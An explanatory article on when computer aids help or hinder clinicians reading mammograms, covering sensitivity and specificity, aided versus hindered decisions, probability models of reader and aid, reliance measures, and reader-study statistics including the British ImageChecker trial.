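# When computer advice helps and when it harms in medical image reading

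## How mammograms are read and what counts as help or harm

Computer aids for medical image reading are programs that mark, score or sort images for the clinician who interprets them. Breast screening is one of their older uses. In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration approved the ImageChecker, which marks suspicious regions on mammograms. Such software is meant to stop clinicians from overlooking cancers that are visible on the image, but it can also lead them to miss cancers. A mark in one place may draw attention away from another, and a clinician who trusts the software may dismiss something she would have acted on if working alone.

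If clinicians catch the same share of cancers with a computer aid as without it, they may have ignored the software, or it may have changed many of their decisions, about as often for the worse as for the better. A British trial of the ImageChecker found no significant average effect. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) attributed that result to gains and losses that cancelled out.

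### The recall decision

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast, and screening programmes offer it to women at regular intervals whether or not they have symptoms. An examination usually consists of several images. In the Barcelona programme studied in *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, staff took two views of each breast. England invites women every three years from age 50 until they turn 71. Its programme screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 for every 1,000 women screened, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026).

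The reader, who interprets the images, is a radiologist, a breast clinician or a specially trained radiographer. The reader decides whether to recall the woman, meaning call her back for further tests, but does not make a diagnosis at this stage. Most recalled women do not have cancer. In England in 2023/24, 68,664 women had further checks and 16,677 of them, about one in four, had cancer (NHS England, 2025).

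A reader can therefore make two kinds of mistake: recalling a healthy woman, who then goes through worry and unnecessary tests, or missing a cancer. A cancer diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due is called an interval cancer, and the three years between screens give it time to grow. Cancers are also rare in screening. England's guidance on image reading, *Breast screening*, sets a minimum of 4,000 screening cases a year for each reader. At 9 per 1,000, about 36 of those cases are women whose cancers the programme finds.

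The same guidance requires two readers to interpret every mammogram. If they disagree, a third reader or a small panel decides, a step called arbitration. Some services also send cases to arbitration when both readers want a recall, to lower a high recall rate. Arbitration can remove unnecessary recalls, but it cannot recover a cancer that neither reader noticed. The second reader may know what the first decided, because blind reading is optional in the English system and the paperwork sometimes reveals the first opinion. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that two readers and an arbiter are the European standard, while single reading is the norm in the United States. If software causes a reader to miss a cancer, a colleague may still catch it under double reading, but single reading lacks that second check.

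Reading an image involves finding a feature and then judging it, and a reader can fail at either step. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, describe how Harold Kundel and his colleagues classified these errors using recordings of where clinicians look. In a search error, the reader's eyes never land on the cancer. In a recognition error, they land on it briefly and move on. In a decision error, the reader looks at it for a long time, or returns to it, and still does not report it. When Kundel's group studied clinicians looking for nodules on chest X-rays, they found that about 30% of the errors were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors. The review *Error and discrepancy in radiology* attributes a larger share, 60–80% of all radiological errors, to failures to see the abnormality, and the rest to misjudgement. The two sets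 of figures rest on different methods and mixtures of cases, so the exact split probably deserves little weight.

The evidence for mammography is rougher. Chen, Dong and Gale (2014), in *Are abnormalities missed in the PERFORMS self-assessment scheme*, looked at three sets of deliberately difficult cases, each interpreted by about 700 readers. Readers failed to recall 16% of the malignant cases. They reported 11.45% of the malignant cases as normal and 4.12% as benign. A "benign" report suggests that the reader saw something and misjudged it, but a "normal" report is harder to interpret because the reader may have looked straight at the cancer and thought nothing of it.

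### What an aid shows the reader

The older kind of aid is computer-aided detection (CAD). The software analyses a digitised mammogram and marks regions that the reader should examine. These marks, called prompts, do not include a diagnosis. They mainly help with search errors, in which the reader never looks at the cancer, by drawing the reader's eyes to it. They help much less when the reader has already looked at the spot and judged it harmless.

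CAD can err by marking harmless tissue or by leaving a cancer unmarked. It can make both mistakes on the same image, with a prompt on a harmless spot and none on the cancer a few centimetres away. Povyakalo and colleagues therefore count a cancer as correctly prompted only if the mark falls on the cancer itself.

Current aids mostly rely on deep learning, in which software learns the features that go with cancer from large collections of images with known outcomes. Many give a score for how likely cancer is, in a region or in the whole examination, so they can inform how readers judge abnormalities as well as whether they find them. Some highlight regions much as CAD did, and some show their findings only when the reader queries a spot. LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI* reports that in the British EDITH trial, which began recruiting in November 2026, the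 software may flag areas where a reader might miss a cancer, while staff make all clinical decisions.

Software can also sort cases by risk. dpa-AFX's *NHS Launches Major Trial To Find If AI Can Diagnose Breast Cancer* reports that in the AI-assisted groups of EDITH, one expert checks a mammogram with a low likelihood of cancer and two check one with a high likelihood. AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI* reports that ten Italian scientific societies have called for AI to decide whether a mammogram gets single or double reading. Sorting can do harm even if it doesn't influence anyone's judgement, because if the software gives a low score to a woman with cancer, her mammogram loses its second reader. If the remaining reader also sees the score, it may sway her too, and the two effects are then hard to separate.

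Psychologists who study automation use the term "automation bias" for errors that people make because they follow automated advice or take the absence of a warning as reassurance. Research in aviation has documented operators who made more errors with a computerised device than without one on the same task. In screening, a reader might recall a healthy woman because the software marked harmless tissue, or miss a faint cancer because the software left it unmarked. A wrong decision made with an aid is not automatically an instance of automation bias, because the reader might have made the same mistake alone.

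### Sensitivity, specificity and the ROC curve

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that readers recall, and specificity is the share of cancer-free cases that they do not recall. Judging a reader requires both measures, since a reader who recalled every woman would have perfect sensitivity but zero specificity.

An invented example shows how the two trade off. A reader gives nine mammograms a suspicion score between 0 and 100. Four of the women have cancer, and their scores are 90, 70, 50 and 30. The five women without cancer get 60, 40, 20, 10 and 5. What the reader achieves depends on the score at which she starts to recall:

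| She recalls at a score of | Cancers recalled | Cancer-free women recalled | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 or more | 2 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 45 or more | 3 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 25 or more | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Her scores and her ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue are the same in every row, and only her willingness to recall differs. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the share of cancer-free women recalled (one minus specificity) for every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen cancer-free case, with ties counting as half. The four cancers and five cancer-free cases here make 20 pairs, and the cancer has the higher score in 17 of them, so the area is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a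 perfect ranking gives 1.

An aid that makes a reader more suspicious of every mammogram will move her along her existing curve, so she will find more cancers but also recall more healthy women. If it instead helps her distinguish women with cancer from those without it, it will raise the curve. Sensitivity can increase in either case, so specificity must be reported alongside it. Even small changes in specificity affect many women. At England's volume of screening, a drop of one percentage point would mean roughly 21,000 additional recalls of women without cancer each year, more than the number of cancers the programme finds.

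The area under the curve also has a weakness, because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no screening programme would accept, while each woman gets a decision at one threshold. An aid could improve a reader's ranking of cases without changing any of the reader's recall decisions. Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, summarises the decisions themselves. It is 0.55 in the middle row of the table, and it would be zero for a reader who recalled women regardless of whether they had cancer.

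### Aided and hindered decisions

All these measures describe a reader's performance in one condition. To find out what an aid changed, researchers have to compare the same reader's decisions on the same case with and without it. Povyakalo and colleagues call a decision "aided" if the reader is right with the aid and wrong without it, and "hindered" if the reader is wrong with the aid and right without it.

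Take 1,000 reader-case pairs, each consisting of one reader and one mammogram that shows a cancer. The numbers are again invented.

| | Recalled with the aid | Missed with the aid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recalled without the aid** | 620 (right both times) | 80 (hindered) | 700 |
| **Missed without the aid** | 80 (aided) | 220 (missed both times) | 300 |
| **Total** | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 0.70 without the aid and 0.70 with it, yet 160 decisions differ. The general relation follows from the way the totals add up. Write *b* for the share of pairs in which the reader is right both times, *a* for the aided share and *h* for the hindered share. Then:

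- sensitivity with the aid = *b* + *a*
- sensitivity without the aid = *b* + *h*
- change in sensitivity = (*b* + *a*) − (*b* + *h*) = *a* − *h*

The pairs that were right both times cancel out, so the net effect is the aided share minus the hindered share, which here is 0.08 − 0.08 = 0. The same subtraction gives the net effect on specificity if the table uses cancer-free cases and "not recalled" counts as the right decision.

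We can infer very little about *a* and *h* from the totals alone. With 700 recalls in each condition, there could be no aided and no hindered decisions, or as many as 300 of each. Povyakalo and colleagues warn against concluding from a null result that readers ignored the software. That conclusion rests on the common assumption that an aid can only add detections, which would make *h* zero and the change in sensitivity equal to *a*. The manufacturer's labelling for the ImageChecker encouraged this reasoning by stating that proper use did not increase the potential for missed lesions.

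The aid does not necessarily cause a hindered decision, because readers are not perfectly consistent. A reader who recalled a certain kind of cancer nine times in ten, whatever the software showed her, would be wrong and then right in 9% of pairs of independent readings (0.1 × 0.9), and right and then wrong in another 9%. The aid would have caused none of these changes, yet they would be slightly more frequent than the changes in the table. "Aided" and "hindered" therefore describe a pair of outcomes, not their cause. Crediting or blaming the software requires further evidence, such as hindered decisions that cluster on the cancers it failed to mark, or more changes than the same readers show between two unaided readings.

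### With the aid, compared to what?

Whether the aid helps depends on what it is compared with. One option is to run the software alone and compare its detections with those of readers. This gives an upper limit on how much correct prompts could help. If the software marked 200 of the 300 cancers that readers in the example missed on their own, it could have rescued 200 decisions. It rescued at most 80, because a reader has to believe a prompt for it to help, and she may have seen many false ones. The software's own accuracy also doesn't show how many decisions it spoiled.

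A programme that is short of radiologists will care more about whether one reader with an aid can replace two readers without one. A favourable answer could be valuable for staffing, but the comparison would not show how the aid affected the reader, who might have done nearly as well as the pair without it. The advice can also reverse depending on which arrangements are compared. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, as of July 2026, suggest against replacing double reading with a single reader supported by AI, but suggest using AI support when two readers remain in place. Both recommendations are conditional, and the guideline panel rated the certainty of the evidence for both as very low.

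To fill in all four cells of the table, each reader must interpret each case twice, once with the computer's advice and once without it. If readers interpret one group of mammograms with the advice and a different group without it, researchers can calculate the two sensitivities and therefore *a* − *h*, but not *a* and *h* separately, however many women take part.

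## Probability models of a reader and an aid

A trial that compares sensitivity with and without an aid treats the reader and the software as a single unit. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) modelled them as two parts of a system, using a method from reliability engineering that calculates how often a system fails from how often its parts fail. They did this partly so that trial results could be applied to ordinary screening. Less than 1% of a screened population has cancer, but researchers include a far higher proportion of cancers in trials to keep them reasonably short.

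The paper deals only with women who have cancer. The reader fails by not recalling the woman, and the aid fails by leaving the cancer unmarked.

### Parallel detection

CAD's designers intended readers to examine the mammogram alone first, then look at the prompts and reconsider. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ImageChecker for use in this order. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record, the system marks regions for the radiologist after the initial reading, to minimise oversights. If readers keep to the procedure, a cancer escapes notice only when the reader and the aid both overlook it. Strigini and colleagues call this "parallel detection". The reader must still judge whatever she or the aid has noticed, so:

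P(cancer missed) = P(both overlook it) + P(at least one notices it, but the reader misjudges it)

Suppose a hypothetical reader misses 24% of cancers on her own, overlooking 12% and misjudging another 12%. This even split is in line with the FDA (1998), which estimated that about half of missed cancers were overlooked and the other half looked benign. She misjudges 12 of every 88 cancers that she notices, or 13.6%. Suppose she then uses an aid that leaves 25% of cancers unmarked. If the two fail independently, both overlook 0.12 × 0.25 = 3% of cancers. She misjudges 13.6% of the other 97%, or 13.2% of all cancers, so her misses fall from 24% to 16.2%.

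Independence is a strong assumption, because a cancer that is faint to a person may also be faint to the software. Strigini and colleagues allow for this with an extra term:

P(both overlook it) = P(reader overlooks it) × P(aid overlooks it) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the reader's and the aid's chances of failure rise and fall together from one cancer to the next. In the table below, the reader and the aid fail independently within each kind of cancer, but both fail more often on the faint kind.

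| Kind of cancer | Share of cancers | Reader overlooks | Aid overlooks | Both overlook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 5% | 15% | 0.75% |
| Faint | 20% | 40% | 65% | 26% |
| All | 100% | 12% | 25% | 5.8% |

The averages are still 12% and 25%, but the share of cancers that both the reader and the aid overlook rises from 3% to 5.8%. The difference of 2.8 percentage points is the covariance. With the same rate of misjudgement as before, the reader misses 18.6% of cancers, so shared difficulty has removed almost a third of the aid's benefit. The covariance can also be negative. An aid that was especially good at detecting the cancers readers find hardest could be very useful even if it did much worse on the others.

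Evidence from real devices suggests that readers and aids tend to find the same cases difficult. The manufacturer's *ImageChecker D v8.1–8.3 User Manual* states that dense breast tissue reduces the sensitivity of both mammography and the device. Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK* reproduces the FDA's summary for MammoReader, a rival device approved in 2002. Three radiologists reviewed mammograms that the original reader had passed as negative before the woman's cancer was diagnosed. MammoReader marked 39 of the 53 lesions that all three thought worth a recall (74%), but 26 of the 56 that just one of them did (46%). These radiologists already knew where the lesions were, so the comparison reflects how suspicious a lesion looks more than how easily it is overlooked. In a study reported by Patient Care, radiologists working without CAD found 82.7% of the cancers that the software marked and 37.4% of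 those that it did not.

Parallel detection cannot make the reader worse in this model, however large the covariance. The cancers that she and the aid both overlook are a subset of those she overlooks alone, and the model assumes that her rate of misjudgement stays the same. The worst possible result in the example is 24%, which occurs when the aid marks none of the cancers she overlooked. The model therefore cannot represent hindered decisions on cancers.

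### Estimates of CAD's potential

Early estimates of how much CAD could help relied on this reasoning. In *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography*, Warren Burhenne, Wood and colleagues (2000) collected mammograms on which 13 facilities had detected cancer, along with 427 earlier mammograms of the same patients. In hindsight, the cancer was visible on 286 of the earlier mammograms. Panels of radiologists reviewed those 286 blind and judged that 115 warranted recall. A CAD system correctly marked 89 of the 115, or 77%. Warren Burhenne and colleagues concluded that prompting could have reduced the radiologists' false-negative rate by 77%.

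The original radiologists had an estimated sensitivity of 79%, with 427 cancers detected and 115 missed. If prompts had led them to detect all 89 of the missed cancers that the aid marked, sensitivity would have risen to 516 out of 542, or 95%. Readers would have had to act on every correct mark, which parallel detection does not require, because the model allows them to misjudge a marked cancer. They would also have had to keep all 427 cancers they found without help, and the estimate relies on parallel detection for that assumption. Nishikawa, Schmidt, Linver and colleagues (2012), in *Clinically missed cancer*, found that radiologists ignored more than two-thirds of the prompts they received. If readers had ignored two-thirds of the 89 correct marks, they would have detected about 30 more cancers, and losing 7% of the original 427 would have cancelled that gain.

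The same inference appears in *Computers Significantly Increase Breast Cancer Detection Rate* (2004), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Its figure of 71% is the share of missed cancers that CAD marked when researchers later ran it on old mammograms, not an increase in the detection rate. According to Health Imaging's *AJR*, Nishikawa and colleagues objected that such retrospective studies had not shown that a radiologist could recognise when the computer had found a cancer.

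The FDA's summary for MammoReader partly answered that objection. It stated that a mark helps only if the radiologist agrees that the spot is suspicious, and it weighted each lesion by the share of the three radiologists who thought it worth a recall. With this weighting, the device marked actionable lesions on 23% of the 327 earlier mammograms. The calculation accounts for correct marks that a radiologist would reject, but it still leaves out cancers that the aid might cause her to miss.

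The ImageChecker's labelling made the further claim that proper use did not increase the potential for missed lesions. This is necessarily true under parallel detection, because a reader who completes her own search, keeps every suspicion she has formed and only then looks at the prompts can add detections but cannot lose any. The claim therefore depends on proper use, and it does not cover a reader who searches less carefully because she expects prompts, or who drops a suspicion because the aid did not mark the spot.

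Even when radiologists use the aid properly, more prompts could lead them to recall more healthy women. Warren Burhenne and colleagues found no significant increase in the recall rate of 14 radiologists after a CAD system was installed (8.3% before, 7.6% after). In MammoReader's specificity study, however, ten radiologists recalled 18.1% of cases with the aid and 15.1% without it.

### The sequential model

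Strigini and colleagues set out the parallel model and then argued against relying on it. In a clinic, readers can look at the prompts before they finish their own search. Looking at the mammogram and the prompts together is faster, and readers may start doing so without noticing. Their performance without the aid may then be a poor guide to how they search or judge with it. Finding and judging may also not be separate steps in the reader's mind, in which case researchers have no clear way to estimate a failure rate for each.

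A reader might also judge a spot differently depending on whether she or the software noticed it first. She would have some reason to, because false prompts can far outnumber true ones. MammoReader placed an average of 3.32 false prompts on each cancer-free case and 1.53 true ones on each case with cancer. At England's rate of 9 cancers per 1,000 women, that comes to about 240 false prompts for every true one.

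Their alternative, the "sequential" model, makes no assumption about how the aid affects the reader. It splits the cancers into those that the aid marks (aid right) and those that it leaves unmarked (aid wrong). The vertical bar means "given that":

P(reader fails) = P(fails | aid right) × P(aid right) + P(fails | aid wrong) × P(aid wrong)

Suppose the reader who misses 24% of cancers alone uses the aid that fails to mark 25% of them, and she then misses 15% of the cancers it marks and 60% of those it does not. In total she misses 0.15 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 26.25% of cancers, so the aid harms her performance overall, although it marks three cancers in four. The parallel model predicted 18.6% for a reader and an aid with the same separate error rates.

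Now suppose that engineers improve the aid until it is wrong on only 10% of cancers:

| Situation | Aid wrong | Reader misses when aid is right | Reader misses when aid is wrong | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | – | – | – | 24% |
| First aid | 25% | 15% | 60% | 26.25% |
| Better aid, same behaviour | 10% | 15% | 60% | 19.5% |
| Better aid, heavier reliance | 10% | 15% | 90% | 22.5% |

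If the reader behaves as before, the better aid turns a loss of 2.25 points into a gain of 4.5, and an aid that is wrong on 20% of cancers neither helps nor harms her. If she comes to rely on the better aid so heavily that she misses 90% of the cancers it leaves unmarked, the gain falls to 1.5 points.

It is hard to predict whether she would come to rely on it more. A reader with England's minimum workload encounters about 36 cancers a year. The first aid would leave about nine of them unmarked, and the better one about four. Strigini and colleagues point out that readers may see too few such failures to notice an improvement and adapt to it. Readers could still become less vigilant for other reasons, for instance a colleague's recommendation or the manufacturer's accuracy figures.

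Much of the gap between 60% and 15% in the example may not be due to the aid. Suppose that, alone, the reader would miss 18% of the cancers that the first aid marks and 42% of those that it does not. This gives the same 24% overall (0.18 × 0.75 + 0.42 × 0.25). The aid then lowers her misses on marked cancers by 3 points and raises them on unmarked cancers by 18. The other 24 points of the 45-point gap would exist without the aid, because the unmarked cancers are harder to detect.

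Strigini and colleagues give this gap the symbol *t* and first call it an "importance index". They then suggest that "coherence index" would be safer, since a class of cancers may mix easy ones that reader and aid both detect with difficult ones that both miss. The third row of the table looks optimistic for the same reason. If the better aid's extra marks are on harder cancers, the reader will probably miss more than 15% of those cancers.

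The difficulty of the cancers also affects which improvements to the aid are worth making. In a numerical example, Strigini and colleagues assume that 90% of cancers in ordinary screening are easy and 10% difficult. On easy cancers, the aid fails 7% of the time, and the reader misses 18% when it fails and 14% when it succeeds. On difficult ones, the aid fails 41% of the time, and the reader misses 90% when it fails and 40% when it succeeds. Overall, the reader misses 18.9% of cancers. Cutting the aid's failures tenfold on easy cancers lowers this only to 18.7%, because the reader does nearly as well on them when the aid fails. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%, although they are only a tenth of the total.

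A second covariance explains the result. For a given average failure rate, an aid does more harm if it fails more often on the cancers where *t* is large. Even if the aid marked every cancer, the reader would still miss the cancers she misses when the aid correctly marks them, unless her own judgement also changed.

### Double-counted evidence and trust

The sequential model takes the reader's failure rates as given. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) instead try to derive a person's accuracy from how she combines her own evidence with the computer's. Their model is not specific to medicine, but it is easy to apply to mammograms. A reader decides between cancer and no cancer, which the basic version treats as equally likely. The evidence consists of cues, such as an irregular outline or a cluster of calcium specks. The reader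 and the aid each have some cues, and the overlap, λ, is the share of the aid's cues that the reader already has.

The model expresses the reader's evidence and the aid's evidence as log-likelihood ratios. Each is the logarithm of the probability of the cues if there is cancer divided by their probability if there is none, so a positive value favours cancer. The reader takes a weighted sum of the two values and decides by whether it is above or below zero. Her weights depend on how far she allows for overlap between the two sets of evidence and on her trust in the aid. Trust of 1 means that she does not discount the aid's evidence beyond any allowance for overlap.

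Kong and colleagues' Bayesian benchmark is a reader who allows fully for the overlap and has trust of 1. If she and the aid are equally capable, she gives her evidence and the aid's a weight of 1/(1 + λ) each. With complete overlap, each weight is one half, so the shared evidence counts once. With the aid, she is always at least as accurate as either of them alone. In the model, a team that does worse than one of its members must therefore be combining its evidence badly.

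Correlation neglect means treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent. A reader who does this double-counts the cues she shares with the aid. When those cues are misleading, their doubled weight can override the cues that only she has.

For such a reader, Kong and colleagues divide the possible combinations of overlap and aid capability into three regions. In "complementarity", the reader with the aid is the most accurate. In "impairment", she would do better alone, and in "automation", the aid would do better alone. Impairment occurs only if λ is greater than 1 − trust/2 and the aid's capability is below

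((trust + 2λ − 2) / trust) × the reader's capability

Capability measures how informative the evidence is, and a party with capability τ is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A reader with capability 1 is therefore right 76% of the time, which matches the 24% error rate in the earlier examples. With trust of 1 and an overlap of 0.9, the formulas give:

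| Aid's capability | Aid alone | Reader and aid, overlap ignored | Reader and aid, Bayesian | Region when overlap is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58.8% | 75.4% | 76.0% | Impairment |
| 0.3 | 65.1% | 75.1% | 76.1% | Impairment |
| 0.8 | 73.6% | 76.0% | 76.3% | Boundary with complementarity |
| 1.0 | 76.0% | 76.6% | 76.6% | Complementarity |
| 1.1 | 77.1% | 76.9% | 77.1% | Automation |

From the first row to the second, the aid becomes more accurate while the team becomes less accurate. The stronger aid has more evidence, but nine-tenths of it repeats what the reader already knows, and the small amount of new evidence does not make up for the extra double counting. Once the aid is capable enough, the new evidence helps the team more than the double counting hurts it.

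Double counting does little damage here. With trust of 1, it lowers this reader's accuracy to at most about 1.3 points below her unaided accuracy, even if the overlap is complete. With trust of 2, the largest loss is about 3 points. Less trust protects somewhat against a weak, repetitive aid but wastes more of what a strong one offers, so trust of 1 is not always best for someone who neglects overlap.

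Kong and colleagues tested the model on ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with one of two language models. In the paired answers they analysed, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. Workers using GPT-4o reached 85.1%, below the 88.4% that GPT-4o scored alone, while those using the weaker Llama-3.1-8b did about as well as Llama alone. Workers gave the AI only about 0.285 of the weight that Bayesian updating would give it.

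This is better evidence of undertrust than of harm from double counting. At a trust of 0.285, even a worker who ignored overlap completely would end up worse off only if the overlap exceeded 86%, and the estimates were 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. The data also ruled out complete neglect of the overlap, but could not show how much of it workers allowed for. Kong and colleagues caution that the estimates may not transfer to medicine, and experiments that record radiologists' probabilities are needed to find out whether they misweigh advice. The model also treats the reader's own evidence as fixed, so it leaves out the possible harm from a reader searching the image less carefully because the aid is there.

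### Misplaced reliance and poor discrimination

Researchers often call reliance on an aid "appropriate" if people accept its advice when it is correct and reject it when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this definition leads to contradictions. A team that performs better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone seems to rely on the AI too little. Yet most of such a team's errors often come from accepting wrong advice, which the definition counts as relying too much. Under this definition, people are also at fault for following advice that was probably right but turned out wrong.

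Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely the human and the AI are to be right on each kind of case. They define reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. Suppose that a reader and an aid disagree on 200 cases, and each correct decision earns one point. They disagree about calcium specks in 100 cases, where the aid is right 80% of the time, and about masses in the other 100, where it is right 30% of the time.

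- Someone who always sided with the aid would get 80 + 30 = 110 right, and someone who always sided with the reader would get 90. The better of the two, 110, is the baseline.
- The ideal decision-maker follows the aid on specks and the reader on masses, and gets 80 + 70 = 150 right. This is the benchmark, and the 40 points above the baseline are the most that combining the two can add.
- The actual reader follows the aid in 140 of the disagreements, 80 over specks and 60 over masses. She gets 68 + 46 = 114 right.

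To explain the missing 36 points, Guo and colleagues calculate how well the ideal decision-maker would do if she also had to follow the aid 140 times. She would follow it in all 100 disputes over specks and in 40 over masses, and get 134 right. The 16 points between 150 and 134 are the "reliance loss", the points lost by following the aid too often. The 20 points between 134 and 114 are the "discrimination loss", the points lost by following it on the wrong cases. They divide each loss by the 40 available points, which here gives 40% and 50%.

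Discrimination loss concerns a reader's ability to tell whether the aid or her own judgement is the better guide to a particular case. It is not a measure of misread images. The two losses need different remedies. Telling this reader to trust the aid less could recover at most the 16 points. To recover the other 20, she would need to learn that the aid is good with specks and poor with masses.

A missed cancer does more harm than an unnecessary recall, and the points can reflect that. The framework fits aids that suggest a decision better than it fits CAD, whose prompts may give the reader no recommendation to accept or reject. Reliance is undefined when the reader's first opinion agrees with the aid's advice, even if both are wrong.

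### Questions that need data

The sequential formula only divides the cancers into two groups and adds up the misses, so it holds for any reader and any aid but cannot show which row of the example describes a real clinic. To find out, researchers have to measure how often readers miss cancers when the aid is wrong. They also need the same readers' unaided results on the same cancers, to tell whether the aid misled the readers or the cancers were simply hard to detect. The 2003 paper leaves the trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms to later work.

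Strigini and colleagues warn that readers may behave differently in trials, where cancers are far more common than in ordinary screening, so measuring these rates in a trial can change them. The formula can correct for a different mix of easy and difficult cancers, but not for readers being more alert.

A similar problem arises with the reader's unaided opinion, which Guo and colleagues' framework assumes researchers know. In the ChatBench data that Kong and colleagues used, workers had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. The same rule in a reading room would make readers judge the image before seeing the aid's prompts. Parallel detection assumes that readers do this, but they may not do so without the rule. An aid could therefore appear harmless in a study with this rule and still do harm where the prompts are on the screen from the start.

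## Reader studies with and without the aid

Researchers usually compare readers' decisions with and without an aid by running a multi-reader multi-case study, or reader study for short. They assemble a set of cases with known outcomes, recruit several readers, and have each reader interpret each case once with the aid and once without it. Because both conditions use the same cases and the same readers, easier cases or more skilful readers cannot explain a difference between the conditions.

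### Order, washout and choice of cases

If every reader worked without the aid first, practice would favour the aided session. Researchers avoid this with a crossover design, in which some readers start with the aid and others without it, so that practice benefits both conditions about equally.

Readers in a crossover study can still remember cases. A reader who remembers her first decision may repeat it, which makes the aid look less influential than it is. If she remembers where the prompts were, her unaided reading is no longer unaided. Researchers therefore leave a gap, the washout interval, between the two readings of a case. The gap was at least a week in the British ImageChecker trial and four weeks in *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Xu, Zhang and colleagues found no sign that accuracy depended on which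 condition came first, although the order did affect reading time. With only eight readers, their check could have missed a modest effect on accuracy.

Without added cancers, a reader would have to read about 6,700 mammograms, twice, to see 60 cancers at England's screening rate. Adding cancers does not arithmetically distort sensitivity or specificity, because sensitivity is calculated only from cases with cancer and specificity only from cases without it. But the choice of cancers affects the results a great deal. If readers catch nearly all of them alone, the aid has little room to improve detection. If researchers pick cancers that the software is known to mark, the aid will look better than it would in a clinic.

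Some studies replace the two separate sessions with a sequential design, in which the reader records a decision, immediately sees the aid's output and decides again. This is quicker and needs no washout period. It probably produces fewer random changes of mind, because the reader starts from her own first answer. But like any study in which readers commit to an answer first, it cannot detect whether having the aid makes them search less carefully.

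### Readers and cases as random samples

A hospital considering an aid wants to know how it would affect its own readers and future patients. The analysis therefore has to estimate how much the result would vary if researchers repeated the study with different readers and cases. If 50 readers each interpret the same 60 cancers, their 3,000 decisions are not independent, because one unusual cancer affects 50 decisions and one unusual reader affects 60.

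A standard method, which Nancy Obuchowski and Howard Rockette published in 1995, starts from each reader's accuracy in each condition. The measure can be sensitivity, specificity or the area under the ROC curve. The method treats each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + effect of the condition + effect of the reader + reader-by-condition effect + error

The reader effect reflects the fact that some readers are better than others, and it cancels out when researchers subtract one condition from the other. The reader-by-condition effect does not cancel, because it represents an aid that helps some readers more than others. The error arises mostly from the particular cases in the set, and since all the readers share those cases, their errors are correlated. The method estimates three covariances:

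- Cov1, between the same reader's errors in the two conditions
- Cov2, between different readers' errors in the same condition
- Cov3, between different readers' errors in different conditions

Cov2 is larger than Cov3 if the aid makes certain cases easier or harder for readers in general. The result then depends on how many such cases happen to be in the set.

An invented study with 10 readers and 100 cancers shows how the calculation works for two conditions:

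1. Subtract each reader's sensitivity without the aid from her sensitivity with it. Suppose the changes, in percentage points, are −3, −2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 10 and 11. The average is a gain of 4 points.
2. Calculate the variance of the ten changes, which is 20, and divide it by the number of readers to get 2.
3. Leave out one case at a time, recalculate all the scores, and use the way they move together to estimate the covariances. Suppose that 2 × (Cov2 − Cov3) comes to 3.
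4. Add the two parts to get 5. The square root, 2.24, is the standard error of the average gain.
5. Go about two standard errors either way. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.5 to 8.5 points, so the study has not shown that the aid helps.

Cov1 has no separate term in the calculation because the variance in step 2 already reflects it. If the researchers had skipped step 3, the interval would have been 0.8 to 7.2 points, and they would have reported a significant benefit. That benefit might hold for other readers of these 100 cancers, but not necessarily for other cancers. Recruiting more readers would not fix this. With 100 readers who varied in the same way, the part from step 2 would fall to 0.2, but the part from step 3 would still be 3.

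Studies can also fail to account for variation among readers. *FOCUS* (2026), which evaluates software for diagnosing brain and spinal tissue during surgery, tests the effect of AI on six readers by reshuffling the results case by case, which allows for a different selection of cases but treats the readers as fixed. Xu and colleagues group their data by pathologist, which allows for differences among pathologists but not for the fact that they all read the same slides.

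### The British trial

*Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity* (Taylor, Champness and colleagues, 2005) reports two experiments with the ImageChecker at five English screening centres. In the first, 50 readers (30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and 5 breast clinicians) interpreted 180 cases, 60 of them cancers. Routine screening had detected 40 of the cancers. The other 20 were interval cancers that a panel of radiologists had classified as misses.

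*Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) describes how the researchers divided the cases into three sets of 60 and randomised the order of the sets and of the two conditions separately for each reader. Readers had the original films on a standard viewer and a paper printout of each mammogram, which carried the prompts in the aided condition. They had a training session first, and the researchers told them to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the prompts. For each case, readers chose between "recall", "discuss but probably recall", "discuss but probably no recall" and "no recall". One aim was to find out whether a radiographer with CAD could replace a radiologist as the second reader.

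The aid made no significant difference. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 0.76 to 0.80 both with and without it. For specificity, it was 0.81 to 0.87 with the aid and 0.81 to 0.86 without it.

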